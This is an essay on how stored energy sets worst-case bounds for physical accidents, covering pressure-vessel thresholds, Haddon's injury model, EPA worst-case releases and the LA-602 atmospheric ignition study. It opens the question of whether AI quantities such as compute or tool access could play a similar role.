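# Energy as a bound on physical accidents, and the search for an equivalent in AI systems

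## What a worst-case bound is, and how energy came to supply one

A worst-case bound is a level of harm that an accident cannot exceed, whatever sequence of events leads up to it. Engineers use such bounds to site explosives stores, design pressure equipment and decide how far a crowd should stand from a test. For physical machinery, the bound usually comes from energy, because a system cannot release more energy than it holds or receives. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems have any property that could supply such a bound is an open question.

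An engineer who knows the volume and pressure of a compressed gas cylinder, such as the tall steel ones in laboratories and welding shops, can work out how much energy the gas would release in expanding to the pressure of the surrounding air. NIST's *NCNR Pressure Vessel Stored Energy Limit Calculation*, a safety document for the neutron research centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts this at about 1.33 million joules, equivalent to about 0.29 kg of TNT. (A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by one metre.) It gives 2.05 metres as the distance at which a person's eardrums would be safe from the blast wave. These figures don't depend on how the cylinder fails, because a corroded wall, a bad weld or a fall that snaps off the valve would all let out the same gas. A flying piece of steel could hurt someone much further away than 2.05 metres, but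 the 1.33 million joules limits the motion of the steel too.

NIST sorts experiments by stored energy. Below 1,356 joules, an experiment needs no formal approval. Between 1,356 and 16,270 joules, the person responsible for high-pressure work reviews it, and anything larger goes to a Hazard Review Committee. A basketball, at 339 joules, falls in the lowest class and a car tyre, at 6,916, in the middle one. Reviewers can classify an experiment without predicting a fault. Whatever its class, every high-pressure system must also meet the engineering code for pressure vessels or offer equivalent protection, which makes a burst unlikely.

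### The terms

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as the cylinder, a charged capacitor or a tank of chlorine. A *bounding quantity* is something measurable in advance whose amount limits the harm a system can do. For the cylinder, it is stored energy, in joules. The engineer also needs a *conversion*, a rule that turns an amount of the bounding quantity into a maximum amount of harm. NIST converts joules to kilograms of TNT, and then to a distance in metres.

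A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the cylinder, the argument might be that the gas holds at most 1.33 million joules, that a blast of that size cannot injure anyone beyond a certain distance, that a locked door keeps everyone further away than that, and that the fragments cannot get through the walls. Each step needs its own evidence (a pressure gauge, test data, an inspection of the door and walls). A safety case normally comes with an *operating limit*, which is a cap on use. The safety claim has been tested within that limit and no longer applies outside it, for example if a technician fills the cylinder past its rated pressure.

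A bound differs from an estimate of likely harm. Most gas cylinders never burst, so the likely harm from one in a given year is close to zero, but the bound stays at 1.33 million joules for as long as the cylinder is full. Even when a vessel does burst, the outcome is usually less severe than the theoretical worst case. *Progress Report* (Cain and Hail, 1994) describes a programme for the US Air Force and NASA that deliberately burst eighteen vessels of nitrogen, sixteen steel cylinders and two composite spheres. The standard theoretical curves assume that the vessel's wall vanishes instantly. Real gas takes time to escape through the opening, so the curves typically predict more pressure than a real burst can produce. The team came near the theoretical extreme by cutting grooves in one cylinder so that it flew apart into fourteen pieces of about equal weight, and they doubted that an accidental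 burst of the same vessel would ever be much worse.

A correct bound on energy can still lead to a wrong bound on harm if the conversion between them omits something. At some points, Cain and Hail measured blast pressures above the curve for the equivalent weight of TNT. They explained that the curve gives the pressure of the wave before it meets a surface, whereas their gauges recorded a wave that the ground had reflected and intensified. No vessel had released more energy than it stored, but an analyst who used the TNT curve as a ceiling on pressure would have been wrong at those points because the curve does not account for reflection from the ground.

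### Conservation of energy as an inequality

Energy changes form and moves about, but its total stays the same. Whatever a system gives off during an accident must therefore come out of what it held at the start or out of what entered it in the meantime. It cannot give up more than its whole store, and this turns the physicist's equation into an inequality. Accidents can also set loose energy that was never in the system at all, as when a spark lights a cloud of dust. With that included, the rule reads:

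$$E_{\text{released}} \le E_{\text{stored}} + E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{outside}}$$

The sum on the right, called the *energy account*, adds the energy stored in the system, the energy that can flow in, and the energy the system can set off outside itself. If an analyst doesn't understate any of the three, the total is an upper bound on the energy of any accident, including those nobody has thought of.

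Stored energy is measured from a baseline. For compressed gas, the baseline is the state in which the gas has expanded to ordinary air pressure and can push no further. A poorly chosen baseline can give a bound that is true but useless. By Einstein's formula, a 60 kg steel cylinder has a rest energy of about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules, equal to more than a thousand megatons of TNT, but nobody plans for its release because no laboratory accident can turn the steel into energy. The analyst must count every form of energy that an accident could release and can exclude only the rest, which requires some knowledge of physics but no list of faults.

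A cylinder standing alone on a bench has no inflow, but a tank connected to a running compressor does. A five-kilowatt motor draws 18 million joules in an hour, more than thirteen times what the cylinder holds. To bound the inflow, the analyst multiplies the maximum power of the supply by the longest time it could run, or relies on a device such as a relief valve, which vents the tank at a set pressure. The calculated bound holds in any accident, provided that something does cut off the supply, while a relief valve helps only if it opens. A fire under the tank is also an inflow, but an inventory of the equipment will not include it.

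Energy that a system sets off outside itself is the easiest to overlook. NIST lists the propane tank of a garden grill at 47,460 joules, which covers only the expansion of the compressed gas. Such a tank commonly holds about 9 kg of propane, and burning a kilogram releases roughly 46 million joules, so burning all the fuel would release some 400 million joules, more than eight thousand times the listed figure. The fuel is inside the tank and the oxygen is outside, but it hardly matters whether the analyst counts the fire as internal or external energy, as long as it is counted. NIST states that its energy limits exclude flammability, and it assesses flammable experiments for both risks.

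### How injury research arrived at energy

Engineers had calculated the energy of boilers and explosives long before anyone proposed energy as the general cause of injury. That proposal came from the study of accidents, starting with Hugh De Haven, an Allied pilot in the First World War who survived a serious crash and wanted to know why he had lived when others had died in much milder ones. According to Haddon's *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, the question stayed with De Haven until the Second World War, when he set out to answer it. He studied people who had survived impacts that should have killed them, at a time when nearly everyone assumed that the way to reduce deaths was to prevent crashes.

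De Haven's 1942 paper analysed cases of workmen and others who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. Without air resistance, a person who falls 150 feet would land at about 30 metres per second, or 67 miles an hour. Some people survived such falls, so speed alone did not decide the outcome. In De Haven's analysis, the outcome depended on how the body gave up its energy, which was determined by the surface it struck and how much force the body could bear. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, credited him as the first to treat injury quantitatively as an exchange of energy.

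The practical lesson was that cars could protect people in crashes that nobody had prevented. Older steering columns had pointed at the driver's chest like spears. In 1966, three of the four large American car makers introduced columns designed to absorb energy. Haddon cited a preliminary estimate that these were cutting injuries and deaths by 70 to 80 per cent among drivers whose cars crashed. The estimate came from a single university group, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

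De Haven had shown that energy mattered in crashes and falls. In 1961 James J. Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell University, claimed that it matters in every injury. Two decades later Haddon quoted him at length in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*: "Injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange." Gibson wanted a good way to classify the sources of injury, so he proposed sorting them by the form of the energy (mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical). He pointed out that such a list could be exhaustive, unlike a list of dangerous objects.

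William Haddon, a physician who later led the US government's road safety agency, reached much the same view three months afterwards. Haddon said he had attended part of the conference for which Gibson wrote but had not heard or read the paper. But Waller, in *Injury Research*, a short overview from 1987, describes Haddon's framework as based on Gibson's observation.

Haddon drew on his training in epidemiology, which distinguishes the agent of a disease from whatever carries it. In malaria, the parasite is the agent and the mosquito is the carrier. An agent is something without which the particular damage cannot occur. Haddon argued that energy is the agent of most injuries, and that moving cars, power lines and hot rivets are its *vehicles*, the objects that bring it to the body. (He treated drowning separately, along with poisons such as cyanide, which interfere with the body's own use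 of energy.) Earlier writers had missed the distinction. John Gordon, who in 1949 was apparently the first to study accidents with the methods used for epidemics, took a loose floorboard for the agent of a fall, although people also fall where no board is loose.

That correction matters to anyone who wants a worst-case bound. If a safety officer removes every loose board in a building, falls may become less frequent, but this puts no limit on them, since stairs, ladders and wet floors remain and nobody can be sure the list is complete. If a certain kind of injury cannot happen without energy, however, a cap on energy limits that kind of injury from every cause at once. Knowing the vehicle is much less useful, because the same 1,500 kg car carries about 145,000 joules at 50 kilometres an hour and four times as much at 100.

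### Ten strategies, and the two that lower the ceiling

In 1970, Haddon published a list of ten strategies for interfering with harmful energy, and by 1980 he had widened it to hazards of every kind, including germs and toxins. The table groups the 1980 version by what each strategy reduces.

| What it cuts | Strategy | Examples that Haddon gave |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1. Do not create the hazard | Producing no plutonium |
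| Amount | 2. Create less of it | Slower vehicles, less lead in paint |
| Release | 3. Keep an existing hazard from getting out | Bolting mine roofs, impounding nuclear waste |
| Release | 4. Change how fast or where it gets out | Brakes, shutoff valves, reactor control rods |
| Contact | 5. Keep hazard and people apart in time or space | Evacuation, walkways over hazards |
| Contact | 6. Put a material barrier between them | Containment structures, surgeons' gloves |
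| Damage | 7. Change the hazard's basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away |
| Damage | 8. Make people or things more resistant | Immunization, earthquake-resistant buildings |
| Damage | 9. Begin at once to counter the damage | Freeing trapped miners |
| Damage | 10. Repair and rehabilitate | Physical therapy, rebuilding after fires |

Haddon stressed that many such measures work without full knowledge of causes. Pasteurization protects people who drink milk even if no one knows which germs were in it, and neighbours of a burning chemical plant can leave before anyone has identified the smoke. He was describing the whole list, but for a worst-case bound, the two strategies that cut the amount of energy differ from the other eight. If a laboratory swaps its gas cylinder for one of half the volume at the same pressure, the ceiling drops from 1.33 million joules to about 0.67 million,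 and no sequence of events can restore the missing half. If the laboratory keeps the large cylinder and builds a steel cage around it, people outside are safer only as long as the cage holds. Showing that it will hold requires considering how the cylinder might burst and what might weaken the steel. An engineer can sometimes do this very well, for instance by building a cage that can absorb the whole 1.33 million joules, but the bound still depends on the cage holding.

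Even reducing the amount of energy gives a worst-case bound only if it limits what the system *can* do. Haddon's list includes "reduce speeds", which could mean putting up a road sign or limiting the engine. Baker and Haddon's summary of the strategies refers to reducing "the speed capabilities of cars". A sign slows most drivers, which makes high speeds less likely but still possible. If a car cannot exceed 100 kilometres an hour on a level road, its kinetic energy there has a ceiling, though a steep hill could add more.

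Another of their examples shows how far a measure can fall short when it depends on people's cooperation. Some 1974 cars would not start until the people in the front seats had completed a sequence that included handling their seat belts. Baker and Haddon reported that about half the drivers of these cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock. That is a large gain, but nearly half the drivers were still unbelted in cars designed not to start that way. Baker and Haddon preferred airbags, which require no action by the driver. Anyone who caps the use of a hazardous system by rule or interlock should expect some of the same evasion, and should not treat the cap as a physical limit in a worst-case calculation.

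### The rate of transfer and the body's threshold

How badly a person is hurt depends on how fast energy reaches the body as well as on the total. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) summarized Haddon's view that damage occurs when energy arrives in quantities or at rates that the body cannot withstand. Haddon gave the example of an astronaut, whose body gains a huge amount of mechanical energy from the rocket and loses it again on the return to Earth. The astronaut is unharmed because both transfers are slow enough to keep the forces below the body's injury threshold.

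In an experiment on the ground, John Stapp, a US Air Force physician, went from 632 miles an hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds while strapped into a harness, with no permanent injury, according to Baker and Haddon. For a 75 kg man, that is about 3 million joules, more than twice the energy of the gas cylinder. A bullet from a small .22 rifle can kill, though it typically carries less than 200 joules, below NIST's figure for a basketball. Stapp's harness spread the energy over his whole body and over more than a second, while a bullet delivers its energy to a few square millimetres in a tiny fraction of that time.

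The same number of joules can do no harm or a great deal, but energy can still bound the worst case if the conversion from energy to harm assumes the worst rate and the worst place of contact. The 1.33 million joules in the cylinder are a ceiling on the energy of any burst, however fast, and the safe distance is calculated by assuming that the gas escapes as violently as it can. Such a bound is imprecise because it treats a slow leak like an explosion, and it will often forbid things that would have been harmless. At very small amounts of energy it becomes uninformative, since a bound that has to allow for a well-aimed bullet cannot show that 200 joules are safe. NIST's lowest class, with its minimal requirements, therefore rests on some judgment about how a pressurized object delivers its energy as well as on the number of joules.

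### The quantities on offer for an AI system

An AI system's computers use electricity and give off heat, but most of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraudulent payments and attacks on computer networks, don't come from that energy. A payment order uses about the same electricity whether it moves ten dollars or ten million, so a worst-case bound on such harms has to use a quantity other than energy.

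Most of the systems in question are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a text it is given. The model handles text in *tokens*, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations the developer uses to produce the model. *Inference compute* is the computation the finished model uses while working on a task. It grows with the length of the work, so a model that writes a long chain of reasoning, or tries a problem a hundred times, uses far more than one that answers in a sentence. *Context length* is the amount of text, in tokens, that the model can process at once.

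On its own, a model only produces text. To do anything else, it needs a *harness*, the software that feeds it input, stores its notes and runs its tools. Suppose a company asks such a system to fix an error in its billing software. The harness passes the relevant files to the model, the model writes a command, and the harness runs the command and returns the result. This repeats until the work is finished or a limit stops it. *Tool access* is the set of programs, accounts, networks and devices through which the model can act. In this example, it might include only a test copy of the software, or it might extend to every customer's live account.

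*Generalization* is a trained model's success on cases that were not in its training data, such as a billing error that no programmer has ever described. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. No gauge measures a model's abilities as one measures the pressure in a cylinder, so testers who don't try hard enough may underestimate them.

Some of these quantities resemble entries in the energy account. What a model has absorbed from its training data is somewhat like stored energy, inference compute like an inflow, and tool access like a means of setting off something outside. Before the system starts work, a developer can count tokens and operations exactly and list the accounts that a harness may open. But the resemblance doesn't provide a conservation law or a way to convert a number of tokens into a number of people harmed. Can inference compute, context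 length, tool access or training data still cap what an AI system could do, as stored energy caps the burst of a cylinder even when nobody has foreseen its faults?

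## How to work out a worst case from stored energy

Before asking whether tokens or tool permissions could take the place of joules, it helps to follow the whole calculation for a physical system. It has six steps:

1. List every form of energy that belongs in the energy account (stored, flowing in or set off outside).
2. Measure the amount of each.
3. Assume that all of it gets out.
4. Convert the energy into damage, for example the distance at which a blast would burst an eardrum.
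5. Compare the result with a threshold.
6. Choose barriers for whatever exceeds the threshold.

Physics determines most of the calculation up to the conversion. The threshold also depends on how much harm people will accept, so two laboratories can agree on the amount of energy and still set different limits.

A large workshop might store compressed air in a 1-cubic-metre steel tank at an absolute pressure of 1 megapascal (MPa), about ten times atmospheric pressure.

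### From source to target

Engineers can record these steps with a method called *energy trace and barrier analysis*. It grew out of the management oversight and risk tree (MORT), a programme for analysing accidents. *Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis*, a chapter in the textbook *System Safety for the 21st Century*, defines an incident as an unwanted flow of energy. The incident becomes an accident if inadequate barriers let the flow injure someone or damage something.

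For each form of energy, the analyst writes down the source, the path the energy could take, the barriers along that path and the target at the end. EG&G Idaho's *Barrier analysis*, a guide to using MORT, lists only energy, barrier and target. The path deserves its own column, though, because the same energy can often reach people in more than one way. A worksheet for the air tank might look like this:

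| Source | Amount | Path | Barrier | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed air | 1.2 million J | Blast wave | Distance, blast wall | Ears and lungs of people nearby |
| Compressed air | The same 1.2 million J | Flying pieces of the tank | Steel or concrete enclosure | People, other tanks |
| Compressor, 5 kW | 18 million J for each hour it runs | Air line into the tank | Pressure switch, relief valve | Tank wall |
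| 100 g of oil from the compressor | About 4 million J if it burns | Fire inside the pipes or tank | Oil separator, regular cleaning | Tank wall, people |
| Weight of the tank (250 kg, on a platform 2 m high) | About 4,900 J | Fall | Bolts, frame | People below |

The compressed air has two rows but counts only once in the total, because energy that throws a piece of steel is no longer available to the blast wave. A calculation that covers only pressure can easily miss the energy in the oil, as it can with the propane in a grill's tank. Compressors leave a film of oil in the pipes, and burning 100 grams of it would release more than three times as much energy as the expanding air.

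An analyst can check the list against the few forms of energy that Gibson named. *EZID*, by de Galvez, Marsot and colleagues (2017), gives machine designers a systematic way to do this. The designer marks every surface through which energy can pass between a part of the machine, the other parts and the worker. Each part gets at least two such surfaces automatically. One is for its weight, because it could fall or tip over, and the other is for the effort of handling it during assembly. Designers who had thought only about the motor would still have to consider both. They also need a separate diagram for each working situation, because a machine under repair may hold energy in different places from one in production.

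De Galvez and colleagues link the severity of harm to the energy that the machine and the worker exchange, and they link its probability to the organization that uses the machine. A designer can therefore work on severity before knowing who the customer's workers will be or how well the customer will train them.

The entries on the list can also interact. *A Novel Hard Analysis Method*, a note by the process safety consultancy Primatech, gives the example of a chemical reaction that runs out of control. Heat from the reaction makes vapour, which raises the pressure until the vessel bursts and releases something flammable. Comparing each form of energy separately with a threshold would understate this accident, but the total in the energy account covers it.

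### The tank in numbers

For the energy of the compressed air, engineers commonly use this formula:

$$E = \frac{PV}{k-1}\left[1-\left(\frac{P_a}{P}\right)^{(k-1)/k}\right]$$

Here *P* is the pressure in the tank (1,000,000 pascals), *V* is its volume (1 cubic metre) and *P<sub>a</sub>* is the pressure of the surrounding air (about 101,000 pascals). The letter *k* stands for the ratio of the gas's two specific heats, which is 1.4 for air. The part before the bracket is the total thermal energy of the air, 1,000,000 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 million joules. The bracket is the fraction that the air gives up as it expands to the surrounding pressure. The pressure ratio of about 0.101, raised to the power 0.286, comes to 0.52, so the fraction is 0.48:

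$$E \approx 2.5\ \text{MJ} \times 0.48 \approx 1.2\ \text{MJ}$$

The other 52 per cent stays in the air, which would end up at about −120 °C if it started at room temperature. The formula assumes that the air expands without friction or taking in heat. Friction would waste some of the energy, and a burst is over too quickly for much heat to enter, so 1.2 million joules is an upper limit.

Some experts prefer Brode's formula, which is more cautious. It gives the energy needed to heat the air in the closed tank until its pressure rises from atmospheric to 1 MPa, about 2.2 million joules. Paulsen (2009) noted in *Pressure Systems Stored-Energy Threshold Risk Analysis*, a review for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, that two published comparisons recommend Brode's formula. PNNL kept the formula that gives the lower figure because a change would have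 disrupted its work and added little. That is defensible for a burst, since the formula PNNL kept already assumes the most efficient expansion possible.

The pressure in the formula should be the highest the tank could reach, which may be well above the gauge reading. PNNL uses the lowest of three pressures: the highest the supply can deliver, 1.2 times the relief valve's setting, and 1.2 times the pressure at which a component would burst. If the compressor cannot exceed 1 MPa, the energy is still 1.2 million joules. If only a relief valve set to 1 MPa limits the pressure, the tank could reach 1.2 MPa, which raises the energy to about 1.5 million joules.

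The conversion to damage again goes through TNT. At the conventional 4,184 joules per gram, 1.2 million joules equals about 0.29 kg. Paulsen used 4,850 joules per gram, which would make it 0.25 kg. NIST's figures for the gas cylinder imply a value of about 4,600. The choice matters less than it seems to, because the distance at which a blast does a given kind of damage grows only with the cube root of the charge:

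$$D = z \times W^{1/3}$$

*W* is the weight of TNT in kilograms and *z* is the distance at which one kilogram would do a given kind of damage. Paulsen's values for *z* are 15 feet (4.6 metres) for a burst eardrum and 6.7 feet (2 metres) for lung damage. For the tank, 0.25 kg of TNT gives distances of about 2.9 metres for a burst eardrum and 1.3 metres for lung damage. With 0.29 kg, the eardrum distance becomes 3 metres.

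The choice of injury threshold makes more difference. With Paulsen's value, the eardrum distance for NIST's gas cylinder would be about 3 metres, compared with 2.05 in NIST's own table. Paulsen consulted two handbooks, one of which puts the lowest pressure that ruptures an eardrum at 2.4 pounds per square inch and the other at 5.1. Paulsen's distances use the higher, less cautious figure. At each threshold pressure, about one person in a hundred would be injured. So although the 1.2 million joules is a true ceiling, the 2.9 metres includes a small accepted risk, and a strict bound on harm would need an added margin.

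If the workshop fills the same tank with cold water, the energy almost disappears. For a liquid below its boiling point, the formula is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta P^2 V$$

where β is the compressibility, about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per pascal for water, and *P* is now the pressure above that of the atmosphere, 0.9 MPa. The result is about 180 joules, roughly one part in 6,600 of the figure for air. At that pressure, water shrinks by only about 0.04 per cent. If the tank splits, the water has to expand only that much before it stops pushing, which is why engineers use water to test pressure vessels.

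The figure of 180 joules holds only if the tank contains nothing but cold water. A 10-litre pocket of air under the lid would store about 12,000 joules. The stretched steel wall also stores energy. Paulsen left this out because it is usually small compared with the energy in the gas, but in a tank 80 cm across with a wall 8 mm thick, it is about 190 joules, roughly as much as in the water. Hot water is far more dangerous. At 180 °C and 1 MPa, water is about to boil, and much of it would flash into steam if the tank burst. Calculated from standard steam tables, the energy of that expansion is about 49 million joules, some forty times the figure for compressed air, although the pressure gauge would show the same reading in all three cases.

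### Where thresholds come from

For more than twenty years, PNNL had treated 1,000 foot-pounds (1,356 joules) as the point where a pressure system becomes a hazard, without documenting why. In 2007, a federal safety regulation took effect that covered pressure systems at Department of Energy sites and set no lower limit. The laboratory then needed to justify leaving small systems out, which led to Paulsen's report.

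Paulsen calculated the effects of a four-inch sphere of air bursting with 1,000 foot-pounds of energy. The blast could rupture an eardrum at about 12 inches and damage a lung at about 5. But nothing in the calculation makes 1,000 foot-pounds a special value. The distances grow with the cube root of the energy, so halving the energy shortens the eardrum distance only to 9 inches, and multiplying it by ten lengthens it only to 25.

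The stronger part of the argument is a comparison with familiar objects. By Paulsen's figures, a road bicycle tyre stores 820 foot-pounds, a mountain bike tyre 2,230 and a car tyre 5,100. Washington state does not require an outside inspection of pressure vessels until about 9,700 foot-pounds. A limit of 1,000 foot-pounds therefore exempts only systems that store less energy than a mountain bike tyre. That is a good reason to spare researchers the paperwork, but it does not show that such systems are harmless. A typical firecracker, at 340 foot-pounds, can badly injure a hand. Paulsen also relied on the laboratory's habit of wearing safety glasses and avoiding brittle materials, so any laboratory that adopts the limit should check that it has the same habits. NIST, which cites Paulsen's report, uses the same limit, 1,356 joules, as the top of its lowest class.

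For electricity, the limits are much lower. The SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California requires *lockout* for hazardous equipment, which means workers must isolate the energy source and lock it in the safe position before they start repairs. SLAC's *Hazard Analysis Procedure* (2026), which took effect on 14 August, makes lockout compulsory above 10 joules of stored electrical energy. Between 0.25 and 10 joules, the worker must evaluate the hazard and consider lockout. A 100-microfarad capacitor charged to 450 volts, a type common in power supplies, holds about 10 joules. A party balloon stores nearly 350 joules by Paulsen's figures, but the capacitor is more dangerous because it can send a current through someone's heart.

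SLAC gives no numerical threshold for moving parts, raised weights, compressed gases, pressurized liquids or chemicals. Workers have to evaluate each case and look for hazards that combine. In SLAC's example, a burst of air from an ordinary utility line would do little to a person on the ground in normal protective gear, but it might startle someone on a ladder into falling. A 75 kg worker who falls 3 metres lands with about 2,200 joules, none of it from the air line. A threshold for the air line alone would miss this energy, so the analyst also has to account for the worker's height.

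### A worst case set by law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a similar calculation from sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. Under 40 CFR 68.25, the company finds the largest amount that could escape if one vessel or pipe failed, and calculates how far away the release would still be harmful. EPA explains that a smaller vessel can count as the worst case if it is hotter, under higher pressure or nearer the site boundary. For toxic substances, the bounding quantity is mass, so engineers already set worst-case bounds with something other than energy.

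The rate of release matters for toxic gas, as it does for energy. EPA tells companies to assume that a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, so a tank holding a tonne of chlorine would release 100 kg a minute. According to *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program*, a consultancy paper written while the rule was still a proposal, EPA first proposed assuming that the whole vessel fails instantly, then changed this to ten minutes after criticism. A tank that splits open can lose its contents in less than ten minutes, so the legal worst case is not an upper limit on the concentration of gas that neighbours might breathe.

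For flammable substances, the regulation requires the company to assume that the whole quantity turns to vapour and explodes. If the company uses a TNT comparison, it counts only 10 per cent of the available energy as going into the blast. This is a reasonable allowance because much of a real vapour cloud contains too much or too little fuel to explode. But the figure is based on past explosions, and conservation of energy would allow all of the energy to go into the blast. Counting all of it would multiply the calculated distance by the cube root of ten, or about 2.15.

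The regulation is stricter about safeguards. South Carolina's environmental regulator, SCDHEC, summarizes the rule as allowing only administrative controls and passive mitigation. Passive mitigation, such as an earth bank around a tank, works without power or an operator. An administrative control can be a written procedure that keeps a tank half full, which lowers the legal worst case even though the tank could still hold twice as much. Such a procedure depends on people complying, as did the seat-belt interlock, which many drivers bypassed.

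Counting only one vessel is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Two tanks with a closed valve between them count separately, even though a fire or a mistake with the valve could release both. Primatech reports that EPA listed many incidents involving vessels close together and asked whether companies should count groups of small containers, such as cylinders in a rack, together. EPA still tells companies in its published guidance to use the largest single vessel. For a rack of fifty equal cylinders, this counts one-fiftieth of what a fire could release.

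The legal worst case is best treated as a standard test that regulators use to sort plants by how much attention they need. According to EPA, a process qualifies for the lightest set of requirements only if its worst-case release would not reach any public place that the rule protects. A company that wants to know how bad an accident could be has to redo the calculation with the whole inventory and the fastest plausible release.

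### Does more energy mean worse injuries?

Thresholds in joules rest on the assumption that more energy makes an injury more severe. Alexander, Hallowell and Gambatese (2015), in *Energy-based safety risk management*, tested this assumption against accident records. They drew 40 reports at random from a database of about 7,250 injuries at 281 private construction organizations, and added a random sample of official investigations into deaths at work. From each report, they extracted the kind and amount of energy involved, the part of the body it reached and the severity of the outcome. They fitted statistical models to these data and found that energy predicted severity, a result they called a tentative confirmation.

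Hallowell, Alexander and Gambatese (2017) then tested, in *Energy-based safety risk assessment*, whether the amount and intensity of energy observable before an incident predicts its severity. This matters more for prevention, because a supervisor can estimate the energy of a load on a crane but cannot know in advance whom it will hit. Safety practitioners have taken from this work a threshold of about 1,500 joules, above which the most likely result of contact is a serious injury or death. A 75 kg person who falls 2 metres lands with about that much energy.

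The evidence supports using energy to decide which hazards deserve attention first, but it is weaker as a basis for a bound. Forty reports is a small sample, and a researcher who estimates the energy from a written account usually knows how badly the person was hurt, which could bias the estimate. The records also cover only accidents that injured someone, so they cannot show how often 1,500 joules does no harm. Above all, the threshold marks only the most likely outcome. An elderly person who falls over on level ground may land with half that energy and die of a broken hip. The threshold is close to PNNL's 1,356 joules, but PNNL counts all the energy a vessel releases, most of which would miss a bystander, whereas Hallowell and colleagues were concerned with the energy that could reach a worker.

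Later work has put the idea to use. Companies try to learn from minor incidents that could have killed someone, but an experiment found that they classified such incidents very inconsistently. *Safety Classification & Learning Model* (Hallowell and Spencer, 2024) describes a scheme that uses energy to classify them more consistently. American electric utilities have adopted a related measure, which Edison Electric Institute's *High-Energy Control Assessments (HECA)* explains. Observers visit a work site, identify the hazards with enough energy to kill, and record how many have an adequate control. Both projects show that people can use the link between energy and severity in everyday work, though neither retests it.

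The last step in working out a worst case is to decide what counts as an adequate control, which the utilities' measure also depends on. Slides by CHASNZ, a construction safety body in New Zealand, give three conditions. The control must act on the source of the energy, deal effectively with the amount present, and keep working if someone makes a mistake after it is in place. A concrete enclosure around the air tank can meet all three. A warning sign fails because it does nothing to the energy, and a relief valve fails if a worker can close another valve in front of it. PNNL forbids placing a valve that can be closed between a relief device and the equipment it protects.

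The engineer then has to size the barrier, such as the cage around the gas cylinder, for the whole 1.2 million joules. If all that energy went into a single 10 kg piece of steel, the piece would fly off at about 490 metres a second, faster than sound. A real burst would spread the energy among many pieces and the blast wave.

### A bound on an event that nobody could test

An engineer can burst a spare tank to check a calculation, but the physicists working on the first atomic bombs could never test one possible accident. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to heat the air around them, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton.

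Their colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him as saying in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". Bethe (1946) was more diplomatic in an article for the public, calling the concern "very well taken" and saying that it needed examining in great detail.

That examination appears in LA-602, a 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which stayed secret until 1973. Bombs had already exploded without igniting the air by 1946, but the report also considered the much larger hydrogen bombs that physicists had in mind.

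Calculating the total stored energy, as for the air tank, would have been useless. If all the nitrogen in the atmosphere fused, it would release something like 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, about as much as the Sun gives off in a week. The three physicists accepted that the energy was there and asked whether a fire could spread to it. A fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation from electrons, which escapes because air at such temperatures is almost transparent to it. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the region cools and the fire goes out, however it started.

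Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so wherever the physicists were uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They assumed that every collision close enough for two nuclei to touch would cause a reaction, that each reaction would have a high energy yield, and that all of this energy would heat the air where the reaction took place. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, called the "safety factor" in the report, fell as the temperature rose. Its lowest value was about 1.6, meaning that the gains would have needed to be 60 per cent higher to match the losses, according to the summary quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

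The lowest value occurred at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, and the physicists also showed how hard those would be to reach. They calculated that the hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres to keep enough of the energy from its own reactions. A bomb would have to use up well over a million kilograms of nuclear fuel to heat that much air, even if it wasted no energy. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In a region that large, radiation would also carry off extra energy as it collided with hot electrons, which would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

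The report's summary first calls a self-sustaining reaction unlikely and then calls it impossible, as the passages in Today I Found Out and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* show. The main text is more cautious. It says that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that some more complicated form of burning might still keep going. It recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. It also warns that a reaction confined to a few hundred metres could still cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination, so a bound on the fire's spread did not bound the harm.

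The argument is persuasive because its assumptions are exaggerated. Each one raises the calculated gains, so the true safety factor was probably well above 1.6, and the physicists did not need to know the exact reaction rate to reach their conclusion. But exaggeration protects only against errors in quantities that someone has thought to include. An overlooked reaction would have added energy that the safety factor did not allow for, as happened with the fuel of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954.

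## How energy bounds fail, and what a bounding quantity must do

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. (A megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT.) The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers knew neutrons would split into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The rest was lithium-7, which they expected to be almost inert.

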